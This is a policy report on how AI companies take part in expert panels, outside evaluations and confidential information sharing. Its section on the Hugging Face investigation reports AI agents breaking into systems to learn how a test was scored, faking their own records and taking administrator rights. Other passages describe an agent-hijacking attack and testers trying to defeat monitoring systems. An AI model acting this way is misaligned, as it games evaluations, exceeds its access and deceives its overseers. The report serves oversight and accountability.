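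The UN General Assembly appointed all 40 members on 12 February 2026 for three-year terms. Four of them work for American technology companies. The vote was 117 to 2, with the US and Paraguay against. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) quotes the American delegate calling the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

The United Nations publishes short biographies of the members, and seven of them show a current post at a company.

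| Member | Company | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Joëlle Barral | Google DeepMind | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation |
| Maximilian Nickel | Meta | Research director |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Microsoft | Leads the AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Silvio Savarese | Salesforce | Chief scientist; also a Stanford professor |
| Andrei Neznamov | Sberbank | Managing director of human-centric AI |
| Román Orús | Multiverse Computing | Co-founder and chief scientist; also a physics professor |
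| Awa Bousso Dramé | CoastGIS | Chief executive |

That is just under 18% of the panel, though the share could be lower or higher depending on what counts as the private sector. Sberbank belongs to the Russian state, as Ukraine's delegate pointed out when he objected to Neznamov's appointment. Four more members have founded or co-founded technology businesses: Tuka Alhanai (Ghamut, a services firm), Vukosi Marivate (Lelapa AI), Piotr Sankowski (MIM Solutions) and Jian Wang (Alibaba Cloud), who now runs a research laboratory. Including them brings the total to 11, more than a quarter of the panel. That excludes the co-chair Maria Ressa, who co-founded the news company Rappler. Founders who have moved to universities may still own valuable stakes in their companies, but the biographies don't show whether they do.

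The company members differ considerably from the engineers on TEAP's early committees. Most work for firms that build and sell AI, and hardly any of the panel's 40 members come from a company that mainly buys it, such as an airline or an insurer. Those customers would have a reason to contradict the sellers. The panel does include people who know how AI is used in practice, such as the chief AI officer of PATH, a global health organisation.

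None of the biographies mentions OpenAI or Anthropic either. This mattered in September, when the panel's first thematic brief covered the breach at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's finding that the incident exposed failures in several layers at once, including network isolation, credential handling and monitoring. A researcher from Google DeepMind or Meta could help colleagues judge whether those failures were unusual for a large developer. But she would have no special access to OpenAI's records, and her employer competes with OpenAI.

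### What the UN resolution leaves open

Governments negotiating the panel argued over its independence from governments but widely agreed that they had to protect it from big technology companies. The resolution they adopted, however, says little about how the panel should work. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes this to political expediency, since governments couldn't agree on fuller principles.

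In the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, an assembly of all member governments sets the rules for drafting and approving reports and handling conflicts of interest. The AI panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must write and apply their own rules. On the day of the appointments, the British delegate urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage disagreements, and to publish what they decided.

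The panel had less than four months between its first meeting on 3 March and its preliminary report on 1 July. The climate panel's assessments take six to seven years and the biodiversity panel's take about three, which gives outsiders time to check several drafts. A short schedule makes company employees more useful, because they know about recent developments before the research appears in journals, but it also gives their colleagues on the panel less time to check what they say.

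The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes its content as a "broad consensus" over which the panel had full discretion, and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that this hides disagreements the panel has a mandate to document. They want the panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions, summaries of its meetings, submitted evidence and its responses to expert comments.

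Company participation makes it more pressing for the panel to disclose who drafts each passage, though this may seem bureaucratic for a panel a few months old. Suppose a member from a developer drafts the passage on how well developers test their own models. She might be a good choice because she knows the subject, but readers should know that she wrote it, and under the current arrangements they can't find out. Readers would also benefit from knowing who sits in any working groups the panel forms and which outside experts it consults. Members must disclose their interests, but those disclosures don't show who worked on what.

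The preliminary report shows no sign that the company members made it flattering to their employers. The panel warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could undermine democratic accountability, and that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Still, readers can't tell from a finished text which criticisms members softened or left out. The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, so the panel has some time to publish its procedures first.

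### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has clearer lines of authority. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published its second edition in February. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers of a team of 33, none of whom lists a commercial AI developer as an employer. They come from universities, think tanks and research organisations, or work independently. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat.

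The review has two stages. Outside specialists first read early drafts of the parts they know about. The writers then put together a consolidated draft, which goes to a group of senior researchers, representatives of industry and civil society, and an advisory panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers consider all the comments and use them "where appropriate".

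Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition. They include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as IBM, the South Korean firms LG AI Research and Naver, and small companies such as Rwanda's Digital Umuganda. Notable absentees include xAI, Mistral, and China's DeepSeek and Alibaba. The report doesn't explain whether they declined or were not invited.

Industry also has some less visible routes into the review. The 30 civil society reviewers include NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. The report lists dozens of informal reviewers without their affiliations, including James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. Governments can nominate whomever they like to the advisory panel. In July 2025, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list showed that Japan had chosen the chief technology officer of Sony Group and Mexico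 the managing director of LobsterTel. Most governments chose officials or academics, but these nominations offer industry the same route that American growers used in the methyl bromide dispute, when their views reached the treaty through a national delegation.

The chair makes the final decision on the first report's scope, writers and wording, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out the principles and procedures for that report. If members of the advisory panel still disagree with a near-final draft, they can have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The principles don't mention company reviewers, so companies have no such right. The UK government (2025) states that the first full report followed these principles. The 2026 edition describes a similar arrangement, in which the writers jointly had full discretion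 over the content and the chair had ultimate responsibility for it.

A company that dislikes a finding can complain, but it can't block the finding or attach a dissent. This protects the report well against open pressure but less well against quieter influence, because the report names the companies without publishing their comments or the writers' replies.

### A proposal that combines all three

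Before the UN settled on a single group of 40, researchers at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and their colleagues proposed a more elaborate structure. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested that a committee of 15 to 20 experts write the main report. Former employees of industry or government could join, but people who currently worked for either, or earned significant consulting fees from them, could not.

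Companies could also have contributed through an industry advisory council, which would have met at least three times a year to discuss trends and comment on the working draft. Its members would have come from large developers, small firms, companies that build applications and companies that only use AI. If they agreed unanimously, they could have added footnotes to the report. A civil society council would have had the same rights.

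The other route was through four working groups of 15 to 20 specialists each, which would have written reports on particular subjects for the committee to use. Each group could have included up to three people with ties to industry or civil society. If all three came from companies, they would have made up 15 to 20% of the group, about the same as industry's share of the actual UN panel. But in the Oxford plan these people would have supplied material for the main report without voting on it.

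The argument for the committee's independence was that scientific credibility depends on it. The industry council was meant to help because people in companies have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks" and may share more of it if they meet the experts regularly. That is plausible, but Morse and colleagues offer little evidence for it. TEAP's experience suggests that companies share information when they have something to gain, such as a market for a substitute. A developer that expects stricter rules whatever it says might want to help make them workable, but if it thinks it can prevent them, regular meetings may just give it more chances to argue against them.

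The council's breadth is the best part of the proposal, because including companies that use AI would have let the committee test developers' claims against their customers' experience. A hospital that has tried to rely on a model for a year can describe failures that the model's developer might prefer not to emphasize. The unanimity rule for footnotes would also have prevented a few large developers from presenting their own objection as the view of the whole industry.

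The plan would have protected the main report from companies more carefully than from governments. A council of 40 governments would have approved the report, and two thirds of them could have rewritten its language. This was meant to give governments a stake in the findings, but it would have let them overrule the experts. The UN's actual panel is better in this respect, since the UN does not review or approve its findings.

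### What each design gains and loses

The argument for excluding company staff is strongest where a panel's decisions have legal consequences. An alert from the EU's scientific panel can trigger an investigation of a named model. If a Google employee voted on an alert about an OpenAI model, OpenAI would have good reason to object, and it would be worse for an employee to vote on her own company's model. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) called for the panel to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest. The Commission's rules require independence from providers to avoid such conflicts.

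The drawback of excluding developers' current employees is that nobody on the panel has current experience inside a developer. Members may not know which documents to ask for, or notice when an answer at a hearing is out of date. Former employees help with this for a while. The panel's power to obtain documents through the Commission makes up for more of the loss. The UN panel and the Safety Report have no similar power, so exclusion would be much riskier for them.

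People who favour admitting individuals argue that a panel needs practical knowledge while it decides what to study and how to interpret it. The United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific panels expand their evidence to include private-sector insights, while preserving integrity and avoiding conflicts of interest. A company employee on a panel can tell the other members early that a popular benchmark no longer distinguishes good models from mediocre ones, sparing them months of work on it. She probably can't tell them about her employer's unreleased models, because she has a duty of confidentiality. The UN panel's company members therefore contribute mostly judgement and general experience, which are harder for outsiders to check than documents.

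The UN's main safeguards are that members serve in a personal capacity and disclose their interests. TEAP members also served in a personal capacity, but TEAP relied as well on members with competing interests to correct one another. There is less of this correction on a panel where most of the company members work for firms that sell AI. Because their employers compete, these members should be quick to spot a rival's exaggeration, but they may be slower to challenge a claim that suits all of them, such as that some kind of outside testing is impractical.

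Limiting companies to reviewing drafts lets a panel consult more of them with less risk. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no employees on the UN panel, reviewed the Safety Report, and none of the reviewers had a vote. The companies' engineers could correct errors in how the report described their own systems, the task that most needs inside knowledge. The drawback is that companies see a consolidated draft only after the writers have chosen its scope and most of its evidence. Reviewers can easily point out a mistake in the draft, but a company that knows of an unpublished risk has no particular reason to disclose it at that stage.

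For a body that only summarises research, having company experts review drafts is probably the safest way to draw on what companies know. It would be safer still if the writers published the reviewers' comments and their own replies, which would require no other change to the process. The UN panel's design is harder to defend until its members explain who drafts what, although nothing suggests that the company employees on it have behaved badly.

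It will be difficult to tell which design works best by comparing the three bodies' results, because their experts overlap. Ten of the EU panel's 60 members, including its chair, are credited in the 2026 Safety Report as chair, writer, adviser or reviewer. Bengio and two other members of the UN panel are also credited, and a fourth, Balaraman Ravindran, was India's nominee to the report's advisory panel in July 2025. If the three bodies agree about a risk, it may be because the evidence is strong or because they consulted many of the same experts.

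## What do companies contribute when outsiders test their models?

The official panels mostly judge evidence gathered by others. Some of it comes from outside evaluators, meaning organisations other than the developer that test a model or examine the developer's safety practices. They include government institutes and private groups such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit. Besides the model itself, an outside evaluator often needs computing power, documents and staff time from the developer, so the developer affects the result before anyone writes a report.

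### From the scope to the published report

Before an evaluation, the company and the outside testers agree on what the testers will examine. OpenAI describes its independent testing as open-ended, with outside teams using their own methods to assess a particular capability, such as planning laboratory work or carrying out cyberattacks. Evaluators can also check a written argument. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its own models, and METR reviews whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The scope matters most when the result is reassuring, because testers who looked only for help with cyberattacks don't know whether the model would help with biological weapons.

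The simplest access is what every customer has. It lets testers check whether the safeguards stop an ordinary user, but when a model refuses a request, they can't tell whether it could have helped. Developers therefore give some testers a version with fewer safeguards, which has its own dangers. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two of its outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a test. A developer that is careful about who gets such a model may be doing so for safety rather than to hide something.

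Some evaluators also see documents and talk to staff. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model works against the people who use it, Anthropic provided existing internal papers, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. The papers included an unredacted copy of the report and a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. An internal review like this is particularly useful because the reviewers should know where the argument is weak.

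The developer's advice matters during the tests too. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, whereas newer models can use tools and work on a task for hours. A tester who sets up the tools badly will underestimate the model. The developer's engineers are most likely to notice the mistake, but they have less reason to mention it if a low score suits their employer.

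Developers also work together on testing methods. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has only companies as members and publishes technical papers on how to test models and manage their risks. The consortium that the US institute launched in February 2024 was much broader, with more than 200 companies, universities and other groups. An industry paper on testing can save outsiders a lot of trial and error, but it may treat the access that companies already give as normal.

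Before publication, the developer usually reads the draft, points out errors and asks the evaluator to remove confidential details. A developer that can also approve the conclusions has far more power. Four developers gave METR internal models and unpublished information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They could approve what METR disclosed about them, but not the report itself.

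### What the government institutes found

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both work with developers under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave a CAISI team early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. This helped the team understand the system's architecture, and they later attacked the released version.

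Outside testers found two new security flaws in an OpenAI agent. At first they thought OpenAI's other protections would stop an attacker from exploiting either one. Then they combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker tricks an AI agent into following hostile instructions, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using and posed as the user on other websites. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the reports.

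The UK institute had deeper access for its work on biological misuse. TMCnet reports that OpenAI supplied prototypes, internal policies and versions of its models with some safeguards removed. The testers could also read the chain of thought, or written-out reasoning, of models that OpenAI used for monitoring. Staff from the institute and OpenAI met weekly. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and the company responded by retraining models, changing how it enforced its policies and making engineering fixes.

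These cases are good evidence that outsiders find problems a developer has missed, and that they find more when the developer helps. They are weaker evidence of what happens when a finding is unwelcome. Both accounts come from OpenAI, directly or at second hand, and a company can fix a software flaw quickly and take credit for the fix. A finding that a model was too dangerous to release would strain the company's relationship with the testers much more.

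Voluntary access can also stop. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The two had worked together before, and the decision caused concern in the British government and at the institute. The institute had no legal power to demand the model, so it could do little. Anthropic still allowed some outside testing, since METR published a summary of its own pre-release evaluation of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, later that month. But a developer that can choose which outsiders test each model can avoid testers it finds difficult.

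### Checking a company's reasoning and defences

A company can draw a wrong conclusion from accurate data, so METR's reviews are useful alongside tests. In one section of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic addressed the danger that AI could automate AI research, relying partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR (2026) judged in May that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

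Anthropic kept inviting reviews after this criticism. METR reviewed two sections of the company's next risk report, in October and November. This counts in Anthropic's favour, although a critical review harms a company much less than a delayed launch does.

METR has also tested companies' defences from the inside. Developers run monitoring systems to catch their own AI agents misbehaving, and METR staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. METR says that an Anthropic employee initiated the first one, so whether outsiders get to run such tests can depend heavily on one person inside the company.

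### The Hugging Face investigation

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) recounts that the agents that breached Hugging Face during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026 also broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood then investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes in unusual detail how they worked and on what terms.

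METR agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, mainly about what the agents did, how they collaborated and how they reasoned. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended and how good the company's own investigation and repairs were. Those are the first questions to ask in judging whether OpenAI was at fault. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

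OpenAI first invited the team for two days at the end of July. It gave them about 285 transcripts, which recorded what individual agents did and thought. OpenAI said it had found these by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search can easily miss agents that took part in the planning but not in the attack. The evaluators pointed out the gaps in their data, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. For the last visit, it ran a simple search for agents that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. By the end, the team had about 1,300 transcripts, along with the agents' messages and files from that board, and had spoken to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

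The extra visits greatly improved the report. For example, the team had assumed that "PHASEONE", a recurring term in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. If OpenAI had allowed only the original two days, the evaluators would probably have published a much less accurate account, and readers could not have known.

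Even so, the team had less access than METR considers necessary for a thorough investigation. METR had published its views on this the day before the first visit. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. The team got the interviews and most of the transcripts, but couldn't run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team also couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure, so it had to ask the company for each set of data.

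The evaluators couldn't check some things because of what the agents had done. The agents had experimented with falsifying their own records, and the team estimates that more than 7% of the transcripts contained some faked commands. OpenAI has said that by 19 July agents had administrator rights over the system that held the message board, and it copied the board's contents only on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think agents probably didn't alter the messages in any important way, but they can't rule it out. They had no transcripts from the days when altering the messages would have been easiest, because that later breach was outside the agreed scope.

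The team also had far too much to read. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the team used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack, for much of the analysis. It overlooked a large amount of data when making one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. The evaluators didn't catch the model lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

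OpenAI supplied both the evidence and the model that was the main tool for reading it. Another developer's model would have been a better choice in principle, but OpenAI would have had to let a rival's system process its confidential records.

OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. It also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the evaluators made some changes in response. They write that concern about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. This is a small example of the worry that Araujo and colleagues raised about government institutes, that closeness to industry might affect their impartiality.

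The outside evaluators' most useful conclusion was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out what the company still hadn't disclosed. The evaluators hadn't seen OpenAI's report in advance and had no mandate to verify it, so their work is not an endorsement of the company's account.

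### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made the same promise. On 29 September, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the steps in the accord are voluntary. The accord's pledge is also weaker than Amodei's and Altman's, because a company could hire an auditor to assess its safety practices without giving anyone an employee's access.

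Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture already had commercial ties to Anthropic. When Anthropic announced the choice in September, it had not yet decided what evaluators could see or how they would report their findings, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

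Anthropic's arrangement with METR went further. By 15 October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the evaluators' findings. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues. Anthropic withholds the design of its models because the evaluators may also work for other companies.

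OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented them as part of its commitments under the accord. The blogger thezvi sets out the terms of each agreement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. These terms are much narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Main limits |
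|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI pre-approves staff contacts |
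| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

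The four organisations will still see far more than an ordinary customer can. Depending on the assessment, OpenAI is offering unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records. But employees also come across information they didn't know to ask for. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

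OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. They may deepen, since its investigation with METR in the summer grew from two days to six. But the current terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi welcomes the agreements but objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

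Interviews are only useful if employees feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, their former colleagues will probably be more cautious when evaluators question them.

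It is too early to compare the results of these arrangements. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report came out after METR staff were embedded at the company, but METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's reports for a year by then, so the reviews don't show what embedding adds. Apollo's four months at OpenAI will run into 2027.

A lawsuit may reveal more than the evaluators can. In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general claims that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. METR and Redwood investigated one of them, within dates that OpenAI chose. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask a court to order the release of records on the others, and OpenAI will have much less say over the scope.

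## How is proprietary information protected?

California can ask a court to order the release of OpenAI's records, but most assessors need the company's consent. Before sharing anything confidential, a company will want to know who else might see it. This is reasonable, although some leaks would hurt the public more than the company.

### What could leak

The most obvious danger is a leak to a rival, who could copy a model's weights or learn which training methods had failed.

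Some technical details are dangerous no matter who owns them. Testers who get past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons end up with instructions for doing so. Testers can publish an ordinary software flaw after the developer fixes it, but a detailed account of how a model helped make a pathogen stays useful to a criminal even after the developer has corrected the model. The developer and the assessor usually both want to keep such information private.

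Prices, launch dates and plans for buying chips are a different problem, because competitors may be happy to share them. If two developers learn at a panel meeting that neither will release a cheaper model before the spring, both can keep their prices high at their customers' expense.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. A developer that obtains the questions may train its next model on them, perhaps by accident, and the model will then score better without having improved.

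### Duties of secrecy in EU law

The EU's basic rule is Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2016), which forbids officials and committee members to disclose professional secrets, even after they leave the job. It specifically mentions information about companies, their business relations and their costs.

The AI Act also requires experts on the scientific panel to keep confidential whatever they learn in their work, according to the article reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. All 60 signed a declaration to that effect before they started, according to the European Commission, which can dismiss anyone who breaks it. For a researcher whose career depends on companies trusting her, the damage to her reputation from leaking a valuable secret would be much worse than losing a part-time role on the panel.

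The best-known breach of the treaty duty of confidentiality harmed an informant. In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, secretly gave the Commission documents showing that the company was breaking competition law. The Commission later let the company have copies of some of them, which the company used to identify him. Switzerland arrested Adams and convicted him of economic espionage. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the European Court of Justice held that the Commission had breached its duty and had to compensate him for half the damage. An employee of an AI company who tells an assessor about an unreported incident would run a similar risk, so confidentiality rules have to protect informants as well as companies.

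Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the law to respect confidentiality, and it allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary. A critic writing on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this gives companies an advantage. The Act doesn't define "strictly necessary", so regulators face a high threshold, while a company can often obstruct access just by claiming confidentiality.

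The complaint about the undefined threshold is fair, but claiming secrecy without support has become riskier for developers of general-purpose models. The Commission's enforcement powers over them began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer that leaves questions blank and cites trade secrets therefore risks a fine. It may still be able to argue for months about whether a document is necessary, and that delay may be all it wants if it is about to launch a model.

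Some of these requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of the content they used to train their models. The AI Act requires these summaries, which show roughly what a developer used without revealing every detail. Legislators had therefore decided in advance how much of this information a company could keep secret, which is often better than leaving officials to argue over each document.

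### Secrecy and disclosure in the US

Several American laws protect proprietary information held by an institute such as CAISI. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Offenders can go to prison for up to a year and lose their jobs. The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to request government records, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from others.

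The Supreme Court made that exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Many lower courts had required evidence that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A developer that gets such a promise from CAISI can therefore be fairly confident that a journalist won't obtain its documents. It can be less sure about the scores CAISI's own staff produce, because the government didn't obtain those from the company.

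Federal advisory committees normally have to meet in public, but the Federal Advisory Committee Act lets them close all or part of a meeting where the discussion would reveal trade secrets. Closing only part is a good compromise, because reporters can hear the experts discuss how to test a model and leave when a company presents its unpublished results.

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also protects some people who reveal trade secrets. An employee is not liable for telling a government official or a lawyer about a trade secret in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of the law. The Act does not clearly protect an employee who tells METR the same thing, because METR is a private organisation. This could matter a good deal as private evaluators take on work that governments might otherwise do.

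### Competitors in the same room

Competition law limits what companies can tell each other on a panel. In the EU, rivals can break the law by exchanging their future prices, even without a formal agreement. American rules against price-fixing are broadly similar. TEAP's engineers needed protection from antitrust law before they could work together.

Most safety findings can be shared without revealing commercially sensitive information, but it can be hard to separate safety from business plans. A developer that tells a panel when it expects to finish testing its next model also tells its competitors roughly when the model will come out. The usual precautions are a written agenda, a chair who stops people when they stray from it, and often a lawyer in the room. An independent organisation can also collect sensitive figures and show the companies only the totals.

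For many years, American antitrust authorities had a rule of thumb for sharing averages of competitors' commercial data. A third party had to collect the data, the figures had to be more than three months old, and at least five companies had to contribute, with none accounting for more than a quarter of any statistic. The authorities wrote the rule for healthcare, but companies in other industries relied on it too. They withdrew it in 2023 as outdated. Only four developers gave METR information for its *Frontier Risk Report*, too few for a table of their average commercial figures to have met the old rule.

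### How the EU panel asks for a developer's documents

Suppose the EU's scientific panel wants to know how well a developer's monitoring systems catch misbehaving AI agents. The developer has run tests but hasn't published the results. The European Commission's rules set out how the panel can try to get them.

| Step | Who acts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Write the request | Rapporteur | Must name the rapporteur and contributors, show that a refusal would prevent the work, and ask for no more than the task needs |
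| Authorise it | Panel members | At least 20 of the 60 |
| Assess it | AI Office | Two weeks from a complete request; weighs necessity and proportionality, taking account of trade secrets; gives reasons for a refusal |
| Send it to the company | Commission | A formal request for documents or information |
| Promise to protect the data | Rapporteur | Must declare that she will use it only for the stated purpose and describe her safeguards; the AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk |
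| Read the answer | Rapporteur and two contributors | Secure access for a limited time, which the AI Office can extend for good reason |
| Publish the opinion | Secretariat | Can withhold an opinion that would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests |

The rapporteur's first difficulty is justifying the amount and level of detail of the documents she requests without having seen them. The developer's summary of its monitoring tests may leave out the failures, but the AI Office may consider a request for every transcript excessive.

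The two-week limit is also somewhat flexible, because the AI Office can ask for more information and the request doesn't count as complete until the rapporteur has supplied it. Even when the office agrees that the documents are necessary, the rules provide only that it "may" prepare a decision for the Commission. But it must report regularly to the European Artificial Intelligence Board on the requests it receives and its decisions.

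Limiting access to three readers would make a leak easy to trace, but it also removes most of the benefit of having a panel. Even if all three readers vote for the request, at least 17 of the 20 members who authorise it will never see the answer. The other members can question the readers' reasoning, but they can't tell whether the readers have misunderstood a table in it.

When an opinion depends heavily on confidential documents, the Commission could give a second group of three members access to them. This would raise the number of people who could leak the documents from three to six, which is still small. The Commission would probably have to amend its rules first.

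The panel has also influenced what companies have to reveal. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published in November 2026, reports that the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, any effects on the EU, and any changes they had since made to their safety practices.

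The Commission didn't say whether the panel had used the formal procedure or whether any member would see the answers. If members only help write the questions, the companies face little risk from leaks. But the members lose the chance to spot gaps in the answers and ask for more, as the METR and Redwood team did when it noticed that OpenAI had given it too few transcripts.

One member of that team, Hjalmar Wijk, sits on the EU panel. He has already read confidential OpenAI records on one of the incidents the AI Office is asking about, but METR's agreement with the company presumably limits what he can tell the rest of the panel. Several outside groups can each hold part of the evidence without being able to combine it.

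### The ozone panel's proposal

TEAP's experts had a similar problem with methyl bromide. Governments asking for exemptions had to explain why their growers couldn't manage without the gas, and some of the evidence came from individual companies. According to UNEP, the application handbook urged governments to combine similar requests so that they would need to include less information traceable to one producer. It also asked them to mark confidential information clearly.

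In 2004 TEAP suggested that the parties write stricter rules into its terms of reference. Members would be barred from revealing a government's confidential information to anyone outside TEAP and its committees, or including it in their reports. If the experts couldn't write a report without revealing the information, they would tell the government that supplied it. The government could then waive confidentiality for some or all of the material, or have TEAP write the report without it.

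This was a suggestion for the parties to consider, so it is more useful as an idea than as evidence of what works. It would have let far more people read the material than the EU's procedure does. The methyl bromide committee alone had 39 members, who could have checked each other's interpretation of the material before TEAP decided what to publish.

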